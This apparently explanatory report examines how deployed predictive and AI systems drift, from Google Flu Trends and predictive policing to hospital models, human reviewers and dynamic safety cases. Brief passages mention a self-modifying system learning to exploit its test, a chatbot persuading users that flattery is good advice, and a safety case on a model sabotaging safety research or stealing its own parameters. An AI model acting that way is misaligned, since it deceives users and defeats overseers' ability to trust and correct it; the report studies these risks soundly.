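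### The rise and fall of Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate from Google searches how much flu there was in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, collects reports from doctors but publishes them one to two weeks later. Google's engineers looked through about 50 million search terms for the few whose popularity had best matched the CDC's past figures. They then fitted a simple formula that used the popularity of those terms to estimate the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness.

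The model underestimated swine flu in 2009, and the engineers revised it. Its most famous error was an overestimate. For the week of 13 January 2013, it estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%.

In *Google Disease Trends*, the company's own account, Copeland, Romano and colleagues say they believe the error arose because heavy news coverage of the flu season led worried people to search for flu. Their software already filtered out sudden jumps in searches, but they had designed the filter for news stories that fade within a week, and this coverage lasted all season. Publicity about the tool itself could also distort its data. When the New York Times printed one of the model's search terms in 2008, searches for that term rose immediately.

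*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) calls the evidence for this explanation tenuous. The estimates were already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, a year before the heavy coverage. They were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. The 2009 version of the model had also performed fairly well on data from earlier media panics over bird flu and swine flu.

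Lazer and colleagues think Google's changes to its search engine were at least partly responsible for the flu model's errors. Google announced in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone with a cold might then search for flu, and the model would count that search as a sign of flu. Searches about treating flu, and about telling it from a cold, did rise and fall with the model's errors. But worried people would make the same searches, and Google never published the full list of terms in its model, so outsiders could not separate the effect of Google's changes from the effect of worry.

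When Copeland and colleagues retrained the same model on data up to 2012, its estimate for that January week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%. Old training data therefore accounted for some of the error, but more than half remained. A different statistical method lowered the estimate to 5.82%.

Google revised the model in 2013. The new estimates were better but still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks. For the 2014/15 season, Google built a model that took in CDC figures as the season went on (Stefansen, 2014, *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*). In August 2015, Google stopped running its own Flu Trends website (Google, 2015, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*).

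Flu Trends was probably better than its reputation. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) compared it with the CDC figures that officials had at the time, which were incomplete because many doctors report late. Outside the 2012/13 season, Flu Trends' average squared error was 2.5 times that of these early figures. Kandula and Shaman then adjusted each new Flu Trends estimate using the previous three weeks of Google and CDC data. This reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012/13.

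That correction worked because the CDC's figures came from doctors, so a redesigned search page could not distort them the way it distorted the search data. The correction did not require settling the dispute about causes.

### Patrols that create their own evidence

Police departments rarely have an independent count of crime to compare with their records. Some of those records come from residents' reports, but others exist only because an officer was there to see the crime. If a program uses these records to decide where officers go next, its earlier decisions influence its later ones.

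Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study this loop with a model of one officer who covers two areas, A and B. An urn of coloured balls stands for the department's records, with one colour for each area. Every day goes as follows:

1. The department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour, and puts the ball back.
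2. The officer discovers a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. The urn's final mix won't reliably reflect this, because it depends on the balls the urn started with and on luck in the early days. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split between the areas is equally likely.

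Ensign and colleagues proved that if the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%. When patrols are evenly split, B produces 11 new records for every 10 from A, or 52.4% of the total. Once B has 52.4% of the patrols, it produces 54.8% of new records. B's share of new records is always higher than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps rising.

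That limit matters less when the rates are so close, because the urn approaches it very slowly. By a rough calculation, an urn that started with 50 balls of each colour would need more than a trillion recorded crimes before B got 90% of the patrols. The process is much faster if old records disappear. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimated rates of drug use in Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of removal each day to imitate programs that train only on recent data. One of the two areas should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share rose towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

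Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and discoveries have equal weight in the Oakland urn, the final share is about 60% according to the paper's equations, which is still wrong but much closer to 56.7% than to 100%.

To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues discard a larger share of the crimes discovered in places that are patrolled more often. Suppose two areas both have a crime rate of 10%, and over 1,000 days one gets 900 patrols and the other 100. The patrols discover 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. The department then discards 90% of the first area's records and 10% of the second's, leaving nine from each. The correction changes only the data going into a program, so a department could use it without access to the program's code. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, it brought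 the predictions close to the true ratio of crime rates between areas, though they remained noisy.

This correction assumes that officers discover crimes at the true rate wherever they go. If they record minor offences in one area and ignore them in the other, discarding records according to how often each area is patrolled will not remove that bias. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might then fail, and cite evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime.

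Their model also assumes that crime rates stay the same. If crime later rises in an area with few patrols, the department may not find out. Suppose area A gets 1% of patrols, and its crime rate doubles from 10% to 20%. Patrols there would discover only one extra crime in 1,000 days. The correction would give that record more weight, but it can't supply the data that more patrols would have collected.

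### When successful treatment looks like a wrong prediction

When police send patrols because of a prediction, the patrols add to the evidence for it. Doctors, however, often act on a prediction to stop it from coming true, as with the readmission programs. Fybish and Susnjak call this a self-negating loop, and retraining the model on the results can undo the benefit.

Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of an emergency hospital admission. A program alerts their doctors, who prescribe a treatment that halves the risk to 20%. Engineers see 20% in the records, conclude that the program overestimates the risk, and retrain it. The new version predicts 20%, which is too low to trigger an alert, so the doctors stop the treatment and the risk returns to 40%. The next version is trained on these results and predicts 40%, and the cycle starts again. The average risk over the cycle is 30%, but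 it would have stayed at 20% if the hospital had kept the first version.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) show mathematically, in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, that predictions in this cycle can swing between two values forever or settle on one, depending on how strongly each prediction affects the next. They settle if, for example, doctors treat patients with higher scores more intensively, so that the actual risk is 40% × (1 − score). The first version predicts 40%, which lowers the risk to 24%. Later versions predict 24%, 30.4% and 27.8%, and the predictions settle near 28.6%. The program is then accurate, but its patients face a higher risk than the 24% they faced under the first version.

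These calculations assume that the patients' underlying risk never changes. If it can, the hospital cannot tell from predictions and outcomes alone why outcomes changed. A fall from 40% to 20% could mean that the treatment works, or that a new vaccine has halved the risk and the treatment does nothing. The hospital should continue the treatment in the first case and could stop it in the second. To decide, it has to know which patients received the treatment and what would have happened to them without it. Some of the tests that separate causes of drift try to estimate this.

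The best evidence that retraining does harm comes from simulations. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises one based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions. After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. A likely reason is that treatment saved some very sick patients, so the retrained model learned from records in which they survived.

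Two programs can also interfere with each other. In the same simulation, developers created a new mortality model after the hospital had started using a program that predicts kidney injury. The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both programs ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The kidney program is an outside change for the mortality model's developers, but for the hospital it is part of its own system. Whether drift counts as exogenous therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

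Retraining helps when the change comes from outside. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed, training it on records from 2016 and 2017 and running it on records from 2018 to 2023. Because the records already existed, the model's predictions could not affect what happened to the patients. Its performance declined mostly between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the original model averaged 0.875 over the six years. Retraining every six months raised this to 0.893, and retraining every three months brought no further gain, at 0.892.

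A hospital has to decide how to update a program without knowing how much of the drift comes from each source. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of feedback loops in which retraining on all past records was more robust than updating on recent ones alone. Older records may include patients the program never affected, but those records can also be out of date.

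Every month, Scotland's health service calculates the risk of an emergency admission in the next 12 months for almost everyone in the country, and general practitioners (GPs) can look up the scores. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of the tool, built using records from 2013 to 2018, when GPs could already see the old scores. If those scores had led GPs to give some people extra care, the new version might underestimate the risk for similar people.

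The new version still seems worth having. Among the 50,000 people it ranked highest, about 4,000 more later had an emergency admission than among the old version's top 50,000. Part of that advantage might come from the same loop, because GPs may have prevented admissions among the people the old version ranked highest.

Liley and colleagues suggest showing GPs the higher of the two scores. In the 40% example, the first version's warning would remain and the treatment would continue. The rule slightly reduces accuracy, and it would also keep old warnings in place after a risk had really fallen. The researchers identified the hazard from how the records were produced and did not measure its size.

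A version trained once, in 2014, also predicted about as well in 2017 as in 2015, so outside change gave little reason to retrain it, at least over those years. The test ended before the pandemic, which could have changed the result.

### A strong average and an unusual road

A self-driving car's surroundings can change without warning, leaving no time to retrain it. Suppose a company's driverless cars have covered 300 million miles with 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Then roadworks close part of a freeway, and several of the cars drive into the closed section.

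No one would have foreseen the problem from the company's record, because rare conditions barely affect an average over so many miles. If one mile in 100,000 runs through a closure of this kind, such closures account for only 3,000 of the 300 million miles. Even if injury crashes were ten times as frequent on those miles, the overall rate would rise by less than 0.01%. The average is good evidence about ordinary driving, but the share of unusual miles can change. During a summer of freeway repairs, for example, the cars would drive on a different mix of roads from the one used to calculate the 80% figure.

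### AI agents after testing

An AI agent's environment is largely software, much of which can change after testing. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order supplies for a ward. The stock database later switches from counting boxes to counting single items. During a shortage, the agent saves a note to order double, and the note stays in its memory after the shortage ends. The hospital then gives it a second ward with different needs. Each change might be harmless alone, but together they could cause large mistakes. The agent's orders also alter the stock records it reads the following week, so its mistakes become part of its environment.

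*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) explains why conventional software tests can miss such problems. Developers often use these tests to establish correctness before release, but an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory, software and work routines change. Failures also often come from how planning, memory, tools and users interact.

There is little direct evidence that these changes cause failures. Mirto and colleagues classified 262 papers, published between January 2019 and March 2026, on how to check systems that act over many steps. They put 105 under behaviour and only 14 under temporal validity, which concerns whether a system stays acceptable over time. These counts reflect how much researchers have studied each topic, not how often agents fail. In three case studies, set in medicine, industry and transport, they trace failures step by step, but they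 constructed the defects themselves and say the cases are not empirical evidence.

Finding the cause of a failure should be easier with an agent than with a hospital program, at least when the cause is in the software. If developers have saved earlier versions, they can restore the old database format or delete the note from memory, then run the same task again. They would have to repeat each run many times, because an agent can take different steps from the same starting point. They cannot return users to their earlier habits, and users may have stopped checking the agent's orders in the meantime.

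## How can reliability be shown for a system that keeps changing?

Engineers can restore an AI agent's old software after a failure, but they cannot restore its users' old habits. Users' changing habits also make it harder to show that the system is reliable in the first place. The usual method is to run a system many times, count its failures, and estimate from them how often it will fail in future. This works well for a batch of valves but less well for a program and a group of doctors who keep changing each other, because their past failures are a weaker guide to future ones.

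### What a reliability test assumes

A count of past failures predicts future ones only under four assumptions:

- Fixed design: people will use the same system that the engineers tested.
- Defined failure: the engineers decided in advance what counts as a failure, and they can recognise one when it happens.
- Stable conditions: later cases, and the people who handle them, resemble those in the test.
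- Informative trials: every trial is a separate draw with the same chance of failure, so past trials are a guide to future ones.

Developers of language models usually keep the design fixed by freezing the model before they evaluate it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the normal sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy, and warns that models which learn during use would disrupt it. An organisation can lose its fixed design even without such models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI applications often depend on another company's language model, which that company may update without notice. Freezing a model also does not stop its users from changing.

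Other assumptions also fail in the intensive-care example. The doctors check less over time, so the conditions of use change. Fatal false alarms look like correct predictions in the records, so nobody counts them as failures.

### How many past cases still count

If a system fails on each case with probability p, its chance of handling n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers set this chance to 5% and solve for p to find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. For large n, p is about 3/n, so if a program has handled 3,000 cases without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%.

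If the developers updated the program after case 2,500, or the doctors changed how they used it around then, the earlier cases may no longer apply. In that case, only 500 cases count and the limit rises to 0.6%. The program may be no worse than before, but the hospital has much less evidence about it. A true failure rate of 0.3%, three times the limit the hospital thought it had shown, would still produce 500 cases without a failure about 22% of the time.

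The hospital would need about 2,500 more clean cases to get back to 0.1%. If something important changes every 500 cases, it will never get there.

A hospital can restart the count on the date of a software update, but it has no obvious point at which to restart when doctors gradually stop checking. It may then count all 3,000 cases and overstate its evidence, or count only the latest 500 and discard good data.

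### A better AI system and a worse result

Many hospitals and factories rely on a person to catch what a machine misses. In an invented example, 1,000 faults occur in each period. An AI system checks for them first, and a human reviewer checks second.

| | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the AI system misses | 50 (5%) | 30 (3%) |
| Share of those that the reviewer also misses | 20% | 50% |
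| Faults that get through | 10 (1%) | 15 (1.5%) |

The AI system improved, but 50% more faults get through. A test of the AI system alone would show only the improvement. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the reviewer could miss no more than a third of the faults that the improved system misses. The numbers are made up, and a rise in the reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 50% is large, but some rise is plausible because a reviewer who rarely finds anything gets less practice and has less reason to look hard.

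The hospital also learns less about its reviewers as the AI system improves. A year after launch, only 30 faults out of 1,000 test whether the reviewer can catch the system's mistakes. If the reviewer misses 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's true miss rate runs from about 31% to 69%.

Multiplying 5% by 20% is correct here because the 20% refers to faults the AI system has already missed. Organisations often know only how well their reviewers do on faults in general. Using that figure instead assumes independence, meaning that the faults the AI system misses are no harder for a reviewer than any others.

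This estimate can be badly wrong if the reviewers and the AI system tend to miss the same faults. Suppose reviewers working alone miss 200 of the 1,000 faults. If their errors were independent of the AI system's, they would miss 10 of the 50 faults it misses. But if both struggle with faint or unusual faults, the reviewers might miss 40 of the 50. Then 4% of all faults would get through instead of 1%, even though each side's own miss rate is unchanged. Given only the two separate rates, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5%.

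Seeing the AI system's answer can also create shared errors. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, inexperienced radiologists were right far less often when the AI system's suggestion was wrong. Their score without AI would have been a poor guide to how well they would catch the system's mistakes.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, similarly warn that engineers should not multiply the reliabilities of the agents in a multi-agent system without evidence that the agents fail independently. They cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A reviewer who learned the job from the AI system they are checking may also tend to fail when that system does.

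### The case for extending reliability engineering

Pan and colleagues believe that established methods can cope with AI systems if engineers reinterpret some of the terms. They describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The result is a wrong action, even though no component seems to have failed on its own. Their programme for catching such failures runs roughly as follows:

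1. Define failure and the conditions of use together. Failure includes unacceptable methods, such as an unauthorised action or a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning. A system that recognises its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person has succeeded.
2. List the ways in which each part and each connection could fail, with causes, warning signs and controls. Engineers know this as failure modes and effects analysis.
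3. Test the system under deliberately harsh conditions, such as reworded questions, broken tools and malicious content.
4. After release, record every failure along with the amount of use, in miles, hours or tool calls.
5. Treat retraining or a stricter rule as a repair, and compare the failure rate before and after it.

Step 4 matters because we can infer little from a count of failures without knowing how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues show this with self-driving cars that four companies tested on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies had to report disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode.

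| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the fewest per mile. Only the declines in disengagements at Cruise and Pony AI are clearly more than chance. Waymo's decline looks borderline under the simplest statistical model, but its disengagements varied more from month to month than that model allows. After correcting for this, Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring rather than report progress.

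Even Cruise's and Pony AI's cars may not have improved. A disengagement can depend on a safety driver's decision to take over, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses dangerous driving when nobody takes over. If drivers came to trust the cars and grew complacent, they would take over less often, and the disengagement rate would fall even if the cars had stayed the same.

Under the programme's rules, evidence applies to only one configuration, so whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, engineers must document the change and retest the parts it affects. Pan and colleagues extend this to systems that modify themselves. They treat every update the system keeps as a repair that needs its own version number, an independent test, and a comparison of failures before and after. They say a person should confirm important updates, and warn that a higher score after an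 update may only mean that the system has learned to exploit the test.

Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, go further in including people by treating human interaction as one of five subsystems, alongside data, models, computing infrastructure and software. They propose measuring AI systems by failure rate and mean time between failures, and they compare drift to ageing. This comparison is helpful up to a point. A bearing wears out with use, at a rate engineers can measure in a laboratory, but a model "ages" when the world around it changes, so two copies of the same model can age at very different rates in two hospitals.

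### The case for new foundations

Researchers who study how people work with machines are less confident that the old methods carry over. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report focused on military systems, finds that most of the literature on setting requirements for such systems assumes software that performs the same way every time. The US Department of Defense tests a system in stages, with development tests first and operational tests once the design matures. The committee considers this reasonable for predictable software but unsustainable for systems that contain AI, mainly because developers update the software constantly. It recommends testing with users before every update, particularly when the update changes what people see or how the system behaves.

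*Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) makes much the same argument, partly in the same words, so the two publications are hardly independent support for it. It adds that industry and government have no consensus on what counts as acceptable testing for such systems. It also calls for new tests with people after any "meaningful" software change or change in the environment, but says that nobody has yet defined "meaningful".

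Mirto and colleagues approach the problem through the testing of AI agents. A conventional test passes only if the result is the same each time, but an agent's steps vary, so testers have to decide how much variation is acceptable. Conventional requirements also link a given input to a correct output, and "escalate appropriately" is hard to write in that form because the right moment depends on the context and on what happened several steps earlier.

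### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mirto and colleagues say that conventional tests remain necessary, and Pan and colleagues say that AI urgently needs new measurements and safeguards. Both want evidence about whole tasks as well as parts, and want it renewed after release. They differ mostly about what is missing. The human-systems researchers think it is test methods, while Pan and colleagues think it is data, because engineers can start with existing statistical methods but have almost no field records that pair failures with the amount of use.

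Showing reliability after a change depends largely on how much of the old evidence still applies. If every update invalidates all of it, engineers can never show that a frequently updated system has a low failure rate, as the 500-case example illustrates. If an update affects only one part, they can retest that part and keep the evidence for the rest. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests checking whether the update changes a component's interface contract, meaning what the component guarantees to the parts around it. If the contract is unchanged, a local check may be enough, but a changed boundary between components may undermine several other claims.

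That rule seems sensible between two pieces of software but risky between software and a person. When the AI system's error rate in the invented example falls from 5% to 3%, its interface stays the same, with the same screen and the same kinds of message. But the reviewer finds fewer mistakes and may stop looking for them as a result. Testing with users before the release would not reveal this either, because reviewers' behaviour takes months to change.

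Established statistics can handle this case. A hospital can count the faults that get past both the AI system and the reviewer before and after the update, and continue counting until reviewers' habits settle. It has to define failure for the AI system and reviewer together, and gather new evidence when people's behaviour changes. Pan and colleagues' framework allows for this because it includes the intended users in the conditions of use. But its list of changes that call for retesting covers only deliberate ones, so no one would report a change if reviewers gradually became less careful.

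The argument for new foundations is stronger when people's standards change. Reliability engineers take the definition of failure as given and count how often failure occurs. If a chatbot gradually persuades its users that flattery is good advice, fewer of them will report a failure, and measured reliability will rise. Collecting more field data won't correct this unless someone the chatbot hasn't influenced decides what good advice is.

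### Safety cases that change with the evidence

The most developed proposal for keeping evidence current builds on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries adopted safety cases after inquiries into disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Engineers traditionally complete a safety case before a system enters service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view that an argument was invalid from the start if it needs updating once the system is in operation.

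In a dynamic safety case, the operator links claims in the safety argument to measurements from daily use, and revises or withdraws a claim when the measurements contradict it. Denney, Pai and Habli set out the idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), with an example from aviation.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how a safety argument can include assumptions about people. Its example is an insulin infusion pump, and the main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, meaning use as the user's guide describes. At each step, developers have to ask what could make the argument fail, and one answer is that hospital staff may use the pump differently. Hawkins therefore adds a supporting argument that the guide defines correct use, staff have had training, and independent auditors check how people actually use the pump.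 The audit reports cannot exist until the pump is in service, so the argument is only partly supported on the first day.

If an audit finds that staff have drifted from the guide, the operator has to work out which claims depended on staff following it. Until then, the operator may have to restrict or stop use of the pump.

The invented fault-checking example fits the same pattern. The thresholds below are illustrative.

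| Part of the safety case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No more than 1.25% of faults get past both the AI system and the reviewer |
| Evidence before use | In trials, the AI system missed 5% of faults, and reviewers missed 20% of those |
| Assumption about people | Reviewers will go on missing no more than 25% of the faults that the AI system misses |
| Indicator | Every three months, managers plant 100 faults that the AI system appears to have missed, and count how many the reviewers miss |
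| Trigger | Reviewers miss more than 25 |
| Response | Managers withdraw the claim, have a second person check every case, and look for the cause |

Planting faults gives managers enough evidence without having to wait for the AI system to make mistakes. If reviewers have started missing half of the planted faults, the trigger will almost certainly go off. It will also go off in about 9% of quarters in which reviewers have not become worse, so managers have to accept some false alarms. The test works only if reviewers cannot tell planted faults from real ones, and if someone removes the planted cases before they affect a patient or a product.

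Engineers call the indicator in this table a safety performance indicator. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires such indicators. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that when a measurement crosses its threshold, the linked claim counts as violated. For a fleet of self-driving cars, responses range from lowering speeds to banning the cars from certain areas to grounding every vehicle.

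A claim can be false even when its indicator looks fine. For instance, reviewers might catch every planted fault but miss a new kind of fault that nobody thought to plant. Ratiu and colleagues list eleven such challenges to their approach, including that operators may be able to monitor only some of the claims in a large safety case and may receive a warning too late to prevent harm. As a partial answer, they propose monitoring the indicators themselves by recording every loss that occurs without a warning from any lower-level indicator.

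### How fast should confidence fall?

A threshold gives a yes or no answer, but some researchers want a number that shows how much confidence in a claim remains. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate this number for software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, the software detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%.

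A simple running average would respond too slowly in use. Ten misses in a row would lower it only from 95.7% to 95.3%, because more than two thousand old results outweigh them. Herd and colleagues divide confidence in a claim into three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. From r good results and s bad ones, they calculate

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

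The program checks video frames in groups of ten and marks a frame as bad if the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If three of the ten are bad, belief is 0.58, disbelief is 0.25 and uncertainty is still 0.17. The method then combines this result with the existing confidence in the claim. Good frames raise confidence gradually, while bad frames add an extra penalty that immediately shifts belief to disbelief. This penalty deliberately departs from standard probability theory so that the method reacts faster.

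Herd and colleagues tested the method only in a driving simulator, where the computer has the position of every cone. A real car has no such record to show which cones it has missed. This problem is worse for an AI system with a human reviewer, because a fault that both miss leaves no record until it causes harm. Herd and colleagues also note that engineers would have to tune the thresholds extensively.

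### Trying this on frontier AI

Reliability is especially hard to show for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because developers discover many of the models' abilities only after training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases for these models but leaves open when and how developers should update them after release. Lee and colleagues offer a partial design in which one software tool would help developers revise the safety case whenever new test or monitoring results arrive, another would help assessors check it, and a public-sector registry would keep the approved versions.

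*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by Sam Bowman of Anthropic (2025), describes the work behind the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means harmful actions such as tampering with safety research or stealing the model's own parameters. The report took about six months, runs to about 60 pages, covers nine routes to catastrophe, and concludes that the risk is very low. Most of the later work consisted of asking hundreds of staff who would notice if the model did something odd, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. An internal team and METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed the report. Both disagreed with some details but agreed with the conclusion.

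The work took a lot of effort, but it turned up a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the nine routes. Bowman expects later reports to be quicker, and Anthropic has committed to writing one for every future model that advances the frontier.

The report covered one model at one time, so it shows how much work it takes to write a safety case but little about keeping one up to date. The model came out in May 2025 and the report that autumn, after people had been using the model for months. The report also excluded sycophancy, on the grounds that it needs different tests and remedies. A dynamic safety case that covered slow changes in users would have to add that work and repeat some of it regularly.

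Updating a safety case creates extra work, even in older industries. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change to a safety case forces many others because its requirements, arguments and evidence depend on one another. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people, also reports that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce.

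### When the document becomes a formality

A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that it was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. Nancy Leveson has made related criticisms of safety cases in general. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and often do so after the design is finished.

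Haddon-Cave also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft, so he is criticizing how people use the method. Hawkins agrees and proposes requiring developers to search for weaknesses in their own argument from the beginning, record what they find, and submit the result to independent reviewers. He has illustrated this only with the simplified pump and says it has yet to be tested on more complex systems.

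Regular updates could make the problem better or worse. New evidence can expose a bad assumption that would otherwise go unnoticed for years. But a manager who receives reassuring updates every month may stop reading them, just as users of AI agents stop reading requests for approval. Staff who find a trigger inconvenient may also raise its threshold a little each time it goes off. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes safety cases that "co-evolve" with the system, but this could also happen in an unwelcome way if people keep adjusting the argument to fit whatever the system and its users have become.

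An operator can guard against this by fixing the thresholds in advance and letting only independent reviewers change them. It can also check how often a trigger has led anyone to restrict the system or withdraw a claim. If that hasn't happened in several years, the system may have been unusually stable, or people may be ignoring the triggers. Managers could find out which by adding a false breach to the figures and seeing whether anyone acts.

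## What do existing standards and laws require?

Operators who set their own safety thresholds can choose lenient ones. Standards and laws could hold them all to a common minimum, but many older standards were written for machines that stay the same after sale. In *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) knew of no standard, published or in preparation, that dealt adequately with the unexpected behaviour of complex systems.

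Some established standards now at least partly cover systems that change along with their users. The table compares eight instruments, some binding and some voluntary. Most call for monitoring, and several allow updates. But none sets a numerical limit on drift, and outside aviation none clearly requires anyone to measure how users' skill or vigilance changes.

| Instrument | Learning after release? | Change in users? | Monitoring in use? | Numerical limit on drift? |
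|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, for safety-related electronics in many industries | Only as a change that engineers assess first | Covers foreseeable misuse, not gradual change | Yes, records of failures | No, though it limits failure rates |
| ISO 21448, for driving functions that can be unsafe without a fault | Only as a newly assessed update | Covers foreseeable misuse | Yes | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | Retraining, followed by new approval | Very little | Yes | No |
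| UL 4600, for products that run without human supervision | Yes, if the safety case stays valid | Covers people near the product | Yes, through safety performance indicators | No, companies choose thresholds |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | No, the model is frozen | Separate rules test pilots | Yes | No, applicants choose thresholds |
| US change control plans for medical devices | Yes, within an approved plan | Only if the plan includes it | Partly | No, each plan has its own tests |
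| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Yes | Recommends attention to it | Recommended | No |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Yes, including planned changes | Requires help against automation bias | Yes, once the rules apply | No |

### Functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with malfunctions in safety-related equipment. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. Traffic lights could need level 1 and the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft level 4, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee. For equipment in continuous use, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 fewer than one per 100 million hours.

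Those limits apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay that burns out. For software, the standard prescribes methods of design and testing. Engineers may change the software later, but they must analyse the effects before the change and repeat the affected tests after it. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

These rules can easily miss a program that becomes less safe because its users check less. No hardware has failed, and nobody has changed the software, so nothing prompts a new analysis.

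ISO/IEC TR 5469, a supplement on AI that the international standards bodies published in 2024, gives guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs extra methods as well, which engineers can identify. For the third, no known methods are sufficient. The supplement also discusses drift in data. The same bodies have been working on a successor that would contain requirements.

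### Road vehicles

ISO 21448 covers cars that are dangerous even though every part works as designed, for example because low sun blinds a camera. It calls such circumstances triggering conditions. Developers search for unknown ones, then redesign the car or restrict where it may drive. The standard also addresses foreseeable misuse by drivers and requires monitoring after release.

Burton and McDermid criticise it for giving no guidance on when the remaining unknown conditions are few enough. They mention one possible target, one hazardous event per ten million hours of driving. To show with 95% confidence that it had met this target, a company would need about 30 million hours without an event. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving eight hours a day, would take just over a year to reach that total. If the company updated the software every month and could not carry its evidence over, each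 version would be driven for about 2.4 million hours. Even without an event, that would only rule out rates above about twelve times the target.

They also list what a person needs to override an automated system effectively: an understanding of its limits, enough time, information from outside the system, and the ability to carry out an action the person now rarely performs. They want safety cases to include evidence on these points. Tests before release cannot show whether people will still have that last ability years later, because they may lose skills they rarely use (deskilling).

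ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It was still a draft when Burton and McDermid wrote. It gives developers a process for the whole life of an AI component, including choosing training data, monitoring the component on the road, and approving it again after retraining. The process concentrates on the AI component rather than on drivers' habits.

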